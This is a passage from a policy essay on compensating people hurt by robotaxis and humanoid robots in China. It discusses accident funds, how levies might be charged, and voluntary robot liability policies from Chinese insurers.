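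A mass software failure would strain private insurers too, so Feng's point about clustered accidents doesn't show that insurance is better than a fund. It suggests that either one would need reserves or outside support for a year of unusually high losses. A layered scheme could provide that for cars as well as reactors, even if the two differ in most other ways.

Feng also fears that replacing liability with a fund too early would weaken safety. A producer that paid the same levy whether its cars crashed or not would have less reason to improve them, and the technology might stop advancing before it had made roads much safer. Feng allows that a fund could replace some liability once the technology matures. Until then, producers could buy insurance or pool money voluntarily, but all their assets should remain available to pay what they owe.

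That objection is strongest against a fund that shields producers from claims. A fund would preserve much of the incentive if it paid only what injured people could not recover elsewhere, then reclaimed the money from the producer whenever it could prove a defect. Yang's algorithm review could help the fund prove defects, since its lawyers would face the same opaque software as the pedestrian, though they could wait longer for an answer. Producers would still avoid paying for flaws that nobody could prove, as they do now.

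The cost of such a fund depends on how often it has to pay. If a fund for 10,000 robotaxis covered the pedestrian's missing 972,180 yuan, one such accident a year would cost about 97 yuan per car, and 20 would cost about 1,944 yuan. With only a short accident record, a regulator could easily set the wrong amount. Regular contributions would let the regulator correct the mistake and charge more for software that crashed more often, whereas a single payment at sale would be set before anyone had seen how the car performed.

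Who pays the levy would also matter. A levy on producers would put pressure on the companies that can change the software, while one on operators would put pressure on those that neglect maintenance. If every company paid the same amount, careful producers and operators would subsidise careless ones.

### Insurance for robots that are not motor vehicles

Household robots and humanoids in shopping centres do not need compulsory traffic insurance, and the road accident relief fund does not cover the injuries they cause. Commercial insurers have started to offer cover. An Zhuo (2025), in *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*, reports that the property-insurance arms of Ping An, CPIC and PICC, all large Chinese insurers, had launched robot policies since September of that year. Ping An's policy covers research and production as well as robots in use. PICC's also covers system crashes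 caused by cyberattacks and faulty algorithms, which TMTPost, in *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots*, describes as a first for robot insurance in China.

Paying for a crashed system is different from paying a person hurt by a robot. Xue Jin (2026) reports in *人形机器人“上保险”护航具身智能走出实验室* that PICC's insurance package for the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 included separate policies for damage to the robots, liability to third parties and liability for AI services, along with cover for personal accidents and cybersecurity. A spectator hit by a falling robot would have to claim under the third-party policy or the accident cover, since insurance on the robot pays only for repairing or replacing it.

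In November 2025 a business incubator at Huazhong University of Science and Technology insured two 60-kilogram humanoid robots for a year, at a premium of about 5,000 yuan each. The maximum payout was 500,000 yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025). It was the first policy of its kind in Hubei province. The university and smaller companies were going to share the robots, and frequent testing would make falls and collisions more likely.

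The premium is 1 per cent of the maximum payout, so the insurer would break even, ignoring its expenses and smaller claims, if one robot in 100 caused a maximum loss each year. With so few humanoids in ordinary use, the insurer can hardly know whether that rate is realistic.

These policies are voluntary. Under article 11 of the Insurance Law, only a statute or an administrative regulation can make insurance compulsory, and the traffic-insurance rules apply only to motor vehicles. A company can choose not to spend the 5,000 yuan and still use its robot, but anyone the robot injures then depends on the company's own money for compensation.

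Even if a company buys third-party insurance, an injured person may not be fully compensated. If a humanoid robot fell on a shopper and caused the same 1.1 million yuan of loss, a policy with 500,000 yuan available for injuries would leave the liable party to pay the remaining 600,000. If the shopper could prove neither fault nor a defect, the liability insurer would normally owe nothing. Compulsory robot liability insurance would protect the shopper if the company could not pay, but compensating accidents without proof of fault or a defect would also require a no-fault rule or a fund.
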